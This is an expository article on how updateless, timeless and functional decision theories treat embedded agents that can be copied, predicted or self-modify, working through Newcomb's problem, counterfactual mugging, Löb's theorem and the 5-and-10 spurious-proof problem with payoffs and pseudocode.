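# Can updateless and functional decision theories handle self-modifying agents that model themselves and others?

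## The problem and the ideas it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among possible actions, given its beliefs and preferences. Most decision theory places the agent outside the situation it faces, much as a chess player sits outside the board. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), drop that assumption. They concern agents that are part of the world they act on. Other agents may therefore hold copies or models of such an agent, and it may be able to rewrite its own code. Neither theory has a complete formal statement, and the obstacles to giving one appear even in a very small example.

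Suppose a computer program, A, must return either 1 or 2. A is deterministic, so its code determines its output. A's world is a larger program, U, which contains A's full source code and a second program, P, that predicts A's output from that code. U runs P, runs A, and computes a payoff from the prediction and the output. A can read U's source code and must return the number that maximizes the payoff.

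The usual way to choose an action is to work out the payoff of each one and take the action with the highest. This treats the world as a function that takes the agent's action as input. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the assumption with Alexei, who plays a video game. Button presses go in, pixels come out, and Alexei can work out what each press would do without thinking about himself. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and her choice is a fact about that environment. An agent in Emmy's position is called an embedded agent, and A is one. U takes no input because it already contains the text of A, and it has exactly one payoff.

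Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what it means to evaluate the actions such a program does not take, since this requires supposing that a deterministic part of the world does something it does not do. Suppose A in fact returns 1. Then "A returns 2" is false in the way that "7 + 5 = 13" is false, and no consistent description of U makes it true. A must still consider this impossible case, because it returns 1 as a result of comparing the two options and rating 1 higher. If its method of comparison had given option 2 an absurdly high value, A would have returned 2, and "A returns 1" would have been impossible. The supposition that A returns 2 when it in fact returns 1 is a logical counterfactual (philosophers say "counterpossible").

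The difficulty is easy to miss from outside, because whoever sets the puzzle can replace A in U with another program and see what U then returns. But Demski and Garrabrant observe that a person who can do this has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, and that making this division is most of the problem. A has to find the division from within, and P may contain a second copy of A, or something that merely behaves like one. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect real machines to get stuck because of this. They worry that nobody can yet write down what people and machines are doing when they deliberate successfully.

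### Newcomb's problem and the copy

Philosophers met the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has since left. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, gives the predictor the agent's source code. This puts the agent in the same situation as program A, with 1 standing for taking one box and 2 for taking both.

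| | Agent takes the opaque box only | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor expected both | $0 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities of the outcomes depend causally, rather than merely evidentially, on the option. The agent's choice now can't change whether the opaque box is full. If q is the probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a CDT agent takes both.

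Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by the payoff an agent should expect on learning that it performs that act. An agent that learns it takes only the opaque box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that learns it takes both boxes should expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box.

The CDT agent argues from dominance, the principle that you should choose an option if it is better than the others in every possible state of the world. The principle applies only when the states are independent of the acts. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student lists "will pass" and "won't pass" as the possible states, notices that not studying is more fun in both, and concludes that she should not study. Her reasoning fails because passing depends on studying. Newcomb's problem is hard because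 the predictor's forecast is independent of the act in one sense, because the act does not cause it, but not in another, because the act is excellent evidence about it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy removes the mysterious predictor. Two identical deterministic programs, each aware that the other is identical, must separately cooperate or defect. In the payoffs of Soares and Fallenstein, with one's own payoff first:

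| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A CDT agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent expects 2 on learning that it cooperates and 1 on learning that it defects, so it cooperates and gets 2. The CDT calculation includes the outcomes that pay 3 and 0, even though they cannot occur when identical programs return identical outputs. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the objection that the players in the two problems differ in what they know. This difference matters for human prisoners, but less for two programs that know they are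 the same program, since each is then the best possible predictor of the other.

An EDT agent can prefer to cooperate even when its opponent is not a perfect copy. Against an opponent that matches its choice 90% of the time, the agent expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent could face similar odds when dealing with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well.

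EDT also has trouble with program A. To rate an act, an EDT agent computes the probability of each outcome given that act, which is the probability of both occurring divided by the probability of the act. If the agent has worked out that it will not perform the act, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding a little uncertainty gives the fraction a value, but that value may not be sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that can take $1 or $100 and nearly always takes the $1. It takes the $100 only when a rare cosmic ray flips its choice, and an agent struck in this way has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An EDT agent with these beliefs treats taking the $100 as a sign that it has been struck, so it values that act at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. It therefore takes the $1, which keeps its belief about what it nearly always does accurate.

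CDT avoids this trap by treating the act as independent of its causes. The usual formal version draws a causal graph, deletes the arrows that lead into the act, and sets the act by hand. When the world contains copies of the agent, this removes too much, because it also treats the copies' acts as independent of the agent's. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum itself remains 7336. They call the link between two things that compute the same function subjunctive dependence. FDT is meant to keep this link while discarding accidental correlations such as the one with the cosmic ray.

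### Programs that refer to themselves

One might suspect that the whole set-up is incoherent. If A contains the text of U, and U contains the text of A, the text seems to have no end. The suspicion is mistaken, and a sentence of English shows why:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Carrying out this instruction produces a complete copy of the instruction. The text has two parts, a command and a quoted copy of the command. The command uses the quotation twice, once as plain text and once in quotation marks. The quotation does not need to contain another quotation of itself, so there is no infinite nesting. Programmers call a program built this way a quine.

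A program that can print its own text can also store the text and compute with it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem gives the general result that, for every computable procedure f that takes a program text and an input x, there is a program e whose output on x is f(e, x). A programmer may therefore put the line "let s be my own source code" into any program, and a compiler could implement it. The construction extends to several programs that refer to each other, which is how A and U can each have access to the other's code. Soares and Fallenstein use a closely related result, Rogers' fixed-point theorem, to let a version of UDT evaluate itself.

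A program can have its own source code and still be unable to predict its output. If A tried to find its output by running its own code, that run would start by running the code again, and so on without end. No other method can always finish and always be right, because a program could apply the method to its own source code and then return a different number from the one the method predicted. A program that reasons about itself therefore has to use methods that can't always predict its output, such as probabilities or mathematical proof. The first formal versions of UDT used proof, because a proof can establish a fact about a program without running it.

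### What a formal theory can prove about itself

The standard setting for such proofs is Peano arithmetic (PA), a formal theory of the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program outputs and about what PA proves. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, Levine (2026) distinguishes "PA ⊢ φ" from □φ, which are easily confused. "PA ⊢ φ" is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that the sentence φ has a proof in PA. □φ is a sentence in the language of PA that expresses, in terms of numbers, that such a proof exists, so it can be used as a step in PA's proofs.

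Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is:

If PA is consistent, then PA ⊬ ¬□⊥.

A consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem says that PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it can prove φ. The theorem is also provable within PA as □(□φ → φ) → □φ, the form Demski and Garrabrant use. Levine notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction.

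The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same device as a quine. It constructs a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", in symbols ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Suppose PA proves ψ. Then it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because PA can verify any of its own proofs, so it proves φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ. The theorem assumes that PA proves □φ → φ, so PA ⊢ □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ and, by the first part of the argument, φ.

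An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove, for sentences in general, that whatever PA proves is true. This is awkward for an agent that acts on proofs, because being able to trust its own proofs seems like a minimal requirement. Löb's theorem also allows spurious proofs. These are valid proofs that if the agent takes a certain action, the result will be bad, but that conditional is true only because the agent finds the proof and therefore doesn't take the action.

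### Fair problems

Comparing decision theories by their winnings requires limiting which problems count. Suppose a judge reads every agent's source code and destroys those that follow FDT. FDT agents do terribly in this problem, but so would followers of any other theory the judge targeted. The result isn't evidence of how well FDT agents choose, because they would be destroyed whatever they chose.

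A decision problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, not on how it reaches its choice, so two agents that would act alike get the same result even if their code differs. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason, but the judge's court is not. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the payoffs must depend only on behaviour in the problem at hand, which rules out a benefactor who gives a million to people who would take both boxes in some other game.

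Defenders of CDT have long answered that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that an agent is no less rational for landing in a situation where irrational people get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can rig a problem to favour any decision rule, even one that picks the alphabetically first option. They reply that a predictor who looked for followers of that rule would be rewarding a procedure, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to a choice. That seems a good answer to the charge of rigging, but convinced two-boxers also deny that winnings are the right measure of rationality, and the reply does not settle that dispute.

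The definition also has a flaw, which Yudkowsky and Soares point out themselves. A problem can penalise any agent that takes the same action as a copy of an FDT agent. The penalty depends only on the action, so the problem technically meets the definition, yet an FDT agent always loses while a CDT or EDT agent may win. They think the proper comparison would require the CDT agent to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no principled and general way to translate one problem into the other. This makes their claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in all fair problems hard to state in a provable form, even apart from the gaps in FDT.

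### Four demands on a solution

A decision theory for program A would have to define "if I did otherwise". It must assign a value to the output that A will not return. That value must reflect that the copy would change its choice along with A, and that taking the $100 would not cause the cosmic ray to strike. CDT and EDT each get one of these cases right.

The decision theory must also let A reason soundly about itself. A may know its own code and may learn its output before it acts. This knowledge should not distort the comparison of options that produces the output. Löb's theorem rules out the simplest way for A to certify its own reasoning.

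The same goes for other agents that model A. Mutual simulation can go on forever, as self-simulation does. A predictor can also announce its forecast, so it matters how A responds to announcements. If A always does the opposite of the forecast it hears, no predictor can tell it an accurate one. If A tends to conform, the predictor can steer it by choosing which self-fulfilling forecast to announce, as Demski and Garrabrant remark. A chooses its pattern of responses, so a good theory should evaluate that pattern.

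Finally, an agent that can rewrite its code should not want to replace its own decision procedure. CDT fails this test. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that is about to be copied and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, it sees that if it stays as it is, both programs will defect and its payoff will be 1, while if it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and its payoff will be 2. So it gives up CDT. If it is offered the same rewrite just after the copying, it refuses, even though its preferences are the same, because its decision no longer causes anything in the other program. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an FDT agent would keep its procedure in all fair problems, "so far as we know", but they offer this as a conjecture, not a theorem.

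## 2009–2010: Timeless and updateless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT), the predecessor of FDT, grew out of the requirement that an agent able to rewrite its own code should not want to replace its decision procedure. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes she had a different one. The agent judges by her current algorithm and preferences, so the test needs no outside standard of rationality. A human may only be able to regret having the algorithm she has, but a program that can edit its own code would act on the wish to change it.

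If a CDT agent learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will examine it on Tuesday, it can causally influence what the predictor finds by adding a line of code that makes it take only the opaque box. With the 99% accurate predictor, the rewrite is worth $990,000 in expectation and the old code $11,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer. (Yudkowsky's predictor makes no mistakes, so the values are $1,000,000 and $1,000.) If the agent first hears of the problem on Wednesday, after the examination, it refuses the same rewrite, just as a CDT agent does once it has been copied.

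A CDT agent with this opportunity would not become a one-boxer in general, because it only has a reason to change how it treats predictors who examine it after the rewrite. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) describes the result as a crippled and inelegant form of TDT.

EDT fails the test too, in a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. A clinical trial gives each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Subjects later receive $1,000,000 if they drank the chocolate soda, and $1,000 if they eat vanilla ice cream. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. At the moment of choice, an EDT agent expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 if it learns that it eats chocolate and 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000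 = $101,000 if it learns that it eats vanilla, so it eats chocolate. But before the trial, a resolution to eat vanilla is no evidence about which soda the agent will get, so the resolution is worth $501,000, compared with $500,000 for chocolate. The agent would therefore pay beforehand to prevent itself from choosing chocolate later.

Causal decision theorists mostly accept these facts but dispute their importance. Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that you should commit to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction. He adds that this turns your future self into an automaton that executes a plan and no longer decides anything. On this view, a good reason to commit beforehand is not a reason to one-box when you are still free to choose. Yudkowsky quotes a similar defence by the philosopher James Joyce, whose character Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and admits that she would have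 been better off as the type who refuses it, like her friend Irene. Joyce says Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

Yudkowsky agrees that wanting a different algorithm is not always a sign of a bad one, since a threat aimed at the algorithm itself can make any agent want to change it. He therefore counts reflective inconsistency against an algorithm only in fair problems, which he divides into two classes. In the narrower class, payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. CDT is reflectively consistent there, and no other algorithm does better. In the wider class, payoffs may also depend on what sort of choice the agent makes, so a predictor can respond to the choice in advance. Newcomb's problem belongs only to the wider class. A philosopher judging a single act may have grounds to stay with the narrower class. That restriction is much less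 attractive for someone designing a program that others will copy and predict, because a program using CDT would discard it as soon as it foresaw a problem like Newcomb's.

### The choice as the output of a computation

Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that would find, at the moment of decision, the choice an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The main step in his argument starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to compute 123 × 456. An observer knows the full physical state of each calculator but has not done the multiplication. If the Mars calculator shows 56,088, the observer can immediately conclude that the Venus calculator does too.

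An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this inference. If neither of two events causes the other, and you know everything that causally precedes them, learning about one should give you no further information about the other. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* therefore adds a node for the result of the abstract computation, with arrows to both displays. The new node behaves like a hidden common cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, the observer will take 56,088 to be the true product.

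An agent's decision is the output of a computation as well, and it gets a node of the same kind. Yudkowsky's short statement of TDT is to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent takes the action a that maximizes

Σ U(w) × P(w, if this computation were to output a),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes w and U(w) is the utility of w. To find the probability, the agent conditions on what it knows about the starting state of its own computation, cuts the arrows into the output node, sets that node to a, and recalculates everything downstream. A CDT agent performs the same surgery, but on its physical act. The words "this computation" refer to the computation that evaluates the formula, and a programmer can arrange that reference with the quine construction. Because the formula supposes an output instead of calling itself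 to find one, it does not set off an infinite regress.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the predictor's earlier filling of the box are both downstream of the output node. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that both therefore change when the agent supposes a different output, so a TDT agent takes only the opaque box. Anything upstream of the node stays fixed. Suppose a gene makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that knows its own preferences already knows whether it enjoys smoking, so deciding to smoke gives it no further evidence about the gene. A TDT agent that enjoys smoking will therefore smoke. This requires the agent to be able to inspect its own utility function, and Yudkowsky's formulation of the theory does not cover agents that cannot.

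In the discussion below *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai soon described a case in which a TDT agent would want to stop using TDT. The agent submits a program to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The other entrants run TDT, know the submitted program's code and cannot modify themselves. Each has an even chance of meeting the submitted program or another TDT program. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If the submitted program runs CDT, a TDT entrant expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT program gets 6, whereas a submitted TDT program would have gotten 5. A TDT agent that had to play the game itself, instead of submitting a program, would thus gain by first turning itself into a defector.

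Yudkowsky replied that the example lay outside the class of problems for which he claimed consistency. He had designed TDT for predictors that respond only to the agent's decision, whereas the TDT entrants also respond to how that decision depends on theirs. He also suggested that the entrants might refuse to cooperate with anyone who submits a CDT program, which would remove the incentive to submit one. He said that it was an open problem who gets to set such a policy first. His defence preserves the consistency claim by narrowing it to exclude cases where several sophisticated agents reason about each other, which are among the cases that embedded agents most need to handle.

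### UDT 1.0

Yudkowsky was slow to publish the details of TDT. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, built an alternative from ideas being discussed on the internet forum LessWrong and some of his own. He imagines a program S that receives an input X, containing all of S's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is another program that calls S. S may be unsure which program the world is, so it uses a list of candidates and a utility function over their complete histories.

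Returning Y on input X affects every program that calls S with that input. It also affects programs that never call S but contain a different subroutine with logically equivalent behaviour, or one that always returns, say, the first bit of S's output. S forms a probability distribution over the histories that would result from each possible Y, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

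S does not at any stage revise the probabilities of the candidate worlds in the light of X. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule, now known as UDT 1.0, as

π\*(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π\*(o) = a).

Here π\* is the agent's policy, o is its observation, u is its utility, and E is the expectation under its prior. The argmax means that at observation o the agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility, given that its policy responds to o with a. An EDT agent would also condition on having observed o, and this is the only difference between EDT and UDT 1.0.

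Such an agent can still respond to what it sees, as an example from Dai shows. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and before each draw S must state the probability that the ball will be red, with a logarithmic score for accuracy. The world program calls S with the input "red" only in the half of all possible orders that begin with a red ball, so S's answer to that input can affect the score only in those orders. The second ball is red in 4/9 of them, so 4/9 is the answer with the best expected score. A Bayesian who updated on the first draw would give the same number. The two methods give different answers only when an answer to one observation affects what happens in worlds where the agent observes something else.

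### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) had already described a problem of that kind. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, Omega, a trustworthy being who predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives it $100. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the $10.

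Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Nesov's own amounts were $100 and $10,000, which make paying worth $4,950. He notes that an agent who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. He rules this out by having the agent hear about the game only after the toss.

A UDT 1.0 agent pays. In Dai's treatment, the world program calls S with the input "heads" if the coin lands heads, and calls Omega's prediction of what S returns for "heads" if it lands tails. The agent's answer therefore affects both branches, and each keeps its prior weight of one half. The agent can still pay if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability r if the agent's answer is to pay and s if its answer is to refuse. Paying is then worth 50r − 5 dollars and refusing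 is worth 50s dollars, so the agent pays whenever r exceeds s by more than 0.1.

Agents that update on the coin flip refuse to pay. A CDT agent refuses because paying would only cause it to lose $10. An EDT agent conditions on heads, which gives tails probability zero, so it expects −$10 from paying and $0 from refusing. TDT's surgery on the output node would change Omega's prediction, but the prediction earns money only on tails, which a TDT agent has also ruled out by conditioning on heads. According to the Alignment Forum, a TDT agent asks what it would have precommitted to given everything it has observed, while a UDT agent asks the same question without its observations. TDT was still incomplete enough for people to dispute whether it refuses, and LessWrong's older entry *Counterfactual mugging* lists TDT's answer as undefined.

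CDT and EDT agents would both have agreed to pay if asked early enough, but the CDT agent would have to be asked earlier. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega scans the agent in order to simulate it. A CDT agent will commit to paying before the scan, because the commitment then causes the simulation to pay. After the scan it refuses, even if it has not yet seen the coin. An EDT agent will still commit after the scan, because its choice remains evidence about the simulation's choice, and refuses only once it learns that the coin landed heads. Even then, either agent might pay if it suspected that it was the simulation. At even odds, a CDT agent that cared about the original's money as its own would value paying at 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100, which is again $45.

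An agent that is sure it is not the simulation gets nothing for its $10. In Newcomb's problem the one-boxer receives the million, but here, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* points out, the benefit goes to another possible self. One answer to this complaint changes the game so that Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents with a policy of paying gain $90 for certain, and agents with a policy of refusing gain nothing. The variant shows that caring about one's counterfactual selves can make an agent richer in every possible world, but it does not remove the complaint about the original game, in which half of the agents disposed to pay end up poorer.

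Commenters on Nesov's post raised a different objection by inventing No-mega, who gives money to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega also pays $100, and the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100p, so refusing is better once p exceeds 9/29, or about 31%. A UDT agent that meets Omega must still take No-mega into account, because it does not update on having met Omega. Most people would give No-mega far less weight than Omega in a world where Omega makes such offers, but the example shows that what an agent should do under UDT in any situation depends on prior probabilities for situations it may already know it is not in.

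### Two buttons, and choosing a whole policy

In 2010 Dai found that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with an experimenter who has an agent press a green or a red button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to press again. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

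The agent knows which occasion it is in, so the two occasions are different observations. UDT 1.0 chooses an action for each observation separately, and its prior includes some probability p that the agent presses red on the other occasion. If the agent treats the two presses as independent, pressing red is worth 5p dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − p), so red is better when p is above 2/3. With p = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. The same reasoning applies on the other occasion, so the agent presses red both times, as it thought likely, and earns $5. If the two occasions were indistinguishable, one choice would determine both presses, and the agent would choose green.

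Correlation between the two choices does not always help. Suppose Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if one chooses A and the other B. If copy 1 believes that copy 2 will match its choice, both options are worth $0. If it believes that copy 2 will do the opposite, both are worth $10, so it may as well take A, and copy 2 reaches A by the same reasoning. A designer could still build a UDT 1.0 agent that succeeds by giving it suitable beliefs about its other instance from the start, but the solution to the coordination problem would then come from the designer rather than the decision rule.

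Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, compares entire policies:

π\* = argmax over π of E(u | π\* = π).

The agent finds the best complete mapping from observations to actions without using its own observation, then looks up the action that mapping assigns to that observation. The button case has four possible mappings.

| First occasion | Second occasion | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
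| Red | Green | $0 |
| Red | Red | $5 |

The agent picks the first row whatever it previously believed about its own habits. For the numbered copies, two mappings tie at $10 each. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie by choosing the same mapping, which gives each copy a different letter. The repair relies on shared code and shared preferences, and does not cover agents that have neither.

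UDT 1.1 also requires a great deal of computation. With k actions and n possible observations, UDT 1.0 compares k options each time it acts, while UDT 1.1 compares kⁿ policies. An agent with two actions and ten yes-or-no sensors has 1,024 possible observations and about 10³⁰⁸ policies. If there are infinitely many possible observations, nobody can even write the policies out as tables. Demski and colleagues conclude that nobody could feasibly build a powerful agent this way, since a realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. They prefer to work with UDT 1.0 and state the conditions needed for its separate choices to fit together. They also need those conditions to prove that such an agent would not modify itself.

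### The undefined conditional

Both versions of UDT use an expectation "given that my policy answers o with a", and the agent's policy is a fixed consequence of its code. Demski and colleagues read the condition as a sentence in the agent's language that means roughly "I do a". While the agent does not know its policy, that sentence is neither a contradiction nor a tautology, and the expectation can have a value. But an agent with its own source code and enough time may find out what it does, and the expectation for every other action is then conditional on an event of probability zero.

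The button case shows how soon this can happen. There, p is the agent's probability that its own program returns red on the other occasion. If the agent works out what the program returns, p becomes 0 or 1. It then presses red if p = 1 and green if p = 0. Both answers are self-consistent, and nothing in UDT 1.0 selects the better one.

Dai postponed the problem by assuming that S has access to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about what would follow from each output. He listed the treatment of such mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. TDT has a corresponding gap, since *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* concedes that it gives no general way to draw the graph's arrows when one computation is only partly correlated with another, or reasons about it without simulating it. The agent's own node is also an idealization. Soares and Fallenstein observe that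 a physical machine's action arises from many transistors, and that some choices take more computation than others and might overheat the machine. A graph that treats the action as a single node omits the information needed to predict the overheating.

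## 2010–2015: Agents that prove what their actions lead to

Dai's updateless agent relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" for its beliefs about what would follow from each possible output. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who took part in the same discussions, replaced the intuition with a search for formal proofs. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), he works with programs U and A like those in the opening example. This is his version of Newcomb's problem, where 1 again stands for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

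```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    return box2 if A() = 1, otherwise box1 + box2

A():
    search all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems
        of the form "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the a that appears with the highest u
```

The arrow is the ordinary conditional of logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A conditional with a false first part is therefore true regardless of its second part, and logicians call it vacuously true.

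A soon finds proofs of "A() = 1 → U() = 1000000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1000", which both follow from the text of U alone. A then returns 1 and gets the million. U calls A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice, and assuming "A() = 1" fixes the result of both calls. The proofs would also cover a predictor that was a different program, if PA could prove it equivalent to A. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, count this as an advantage over graphs of the kind TDT uses. There is no need to identify the agent's copies and draw arrows to them, because any proof of what U returns already accounts for them.

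One of the two theorems supposes that A returns 2, which is false. If A had a proof that it does not return 2, short enough to leave room for a few more steps within its length limit, it could prove anything about returning 2, including that doing so yields a billion. It would then return 2, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA proves only truths, A cannot find such a short proof.

This protection works because A goes through every proof up to the limit before it acts. Slepnev was unhappy with the limit, an arbitrary number that nothing in U determines. An agent without a limit has to stop searching at some other point, such as when it has found one utility for each action. It may then find a vacuous theorem that gives an action a low utility, and stop before reaching the equally vacuous theorem that gives the same action a billion.

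### The 5-and-10 problem

The standard illustration of this danger is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, for an agent that cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant use this agent and world:

```
A():
    search at length for a proof of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y taken from 0, 5 and 10
    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10

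U():
    return A()
```

If A searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though U returns whatever A returns. To see why, let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

1. Assume □P, that is, that PA proves P.
2. A's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since x > y, A returns 5.
3. U returns what A returns, so U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A returns 5, "A() = 10" is false. The second half of P is vacuously true.
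5. So □P → P. The reasoning up to here used only the source code of A and U, and PA can reproduce it, so PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. A finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Line 1 assumes that P has a proof, and lines 2 to 5 show only what would follow. Löb's theorem turns that conditional result into an actual proof of P. This proof is spurious, since its claim about the $10 is true only because A takes the $5. PA has not proved anything false. It also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10", and both conditionals about the $10 are true because A never takes it. For the same reason, A will never see evidence that the $10 was worth more, and further thought will not correct A's error.

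This agent treats its actions differently, because it takes the $10 only by default. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) studies agents that treat their actions alike. For each action a, such an agent tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first u for which PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". It then takes the action with the highest stored utility. To avoid endless searches, it uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a sentence has a proof.

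Suppose PA proves that this agent does not take the $10. Every conditional about taking the $10 is then provable, so the agent stores whichever utility it tries first. If it tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5, it stores 0 and 5 and takes the $5. So if it is provable that the agent refuses the $10, the agent refuses the $10, and Löb's theorem again supplies the proof. Benson-Tilsen's general theorem predicts the agent's action from the true utilities and the first utility tried for each action. In the 5-and-10 problem, with ties going to the $10, it gives these results:

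| First utility tried for the $5 | First utility tried for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| Any | 10 | $10 |

In the second row, the agent takes the right bill for a bad reason. It proves that it will not take the $5 and concludes from this that the $5 is worth nothing.

The argument depends on the agent's knowledge of its own search order. The agent must know that it will find the spurious proof before the genuine one, not just that the spurious proof exists. Without this restriction, the agent could prove by the same reasoning that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

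In the discussion below Slepnev's next post on the subject, one participant pointed out that even if an agent searched in a sensible order, such as shortest proofs first, a malicious designer could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would therefore depend on fine details of the order. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) illustrates the danger with a proof searcher, Q, that supplies proofs to an agent. Q looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. If Q finds the proof, the agent takes action 1 and the statement becomes true, so by Löb's theorem Q does find it. The agent gets 5 instead of the available 10, although every proof it received was valid.

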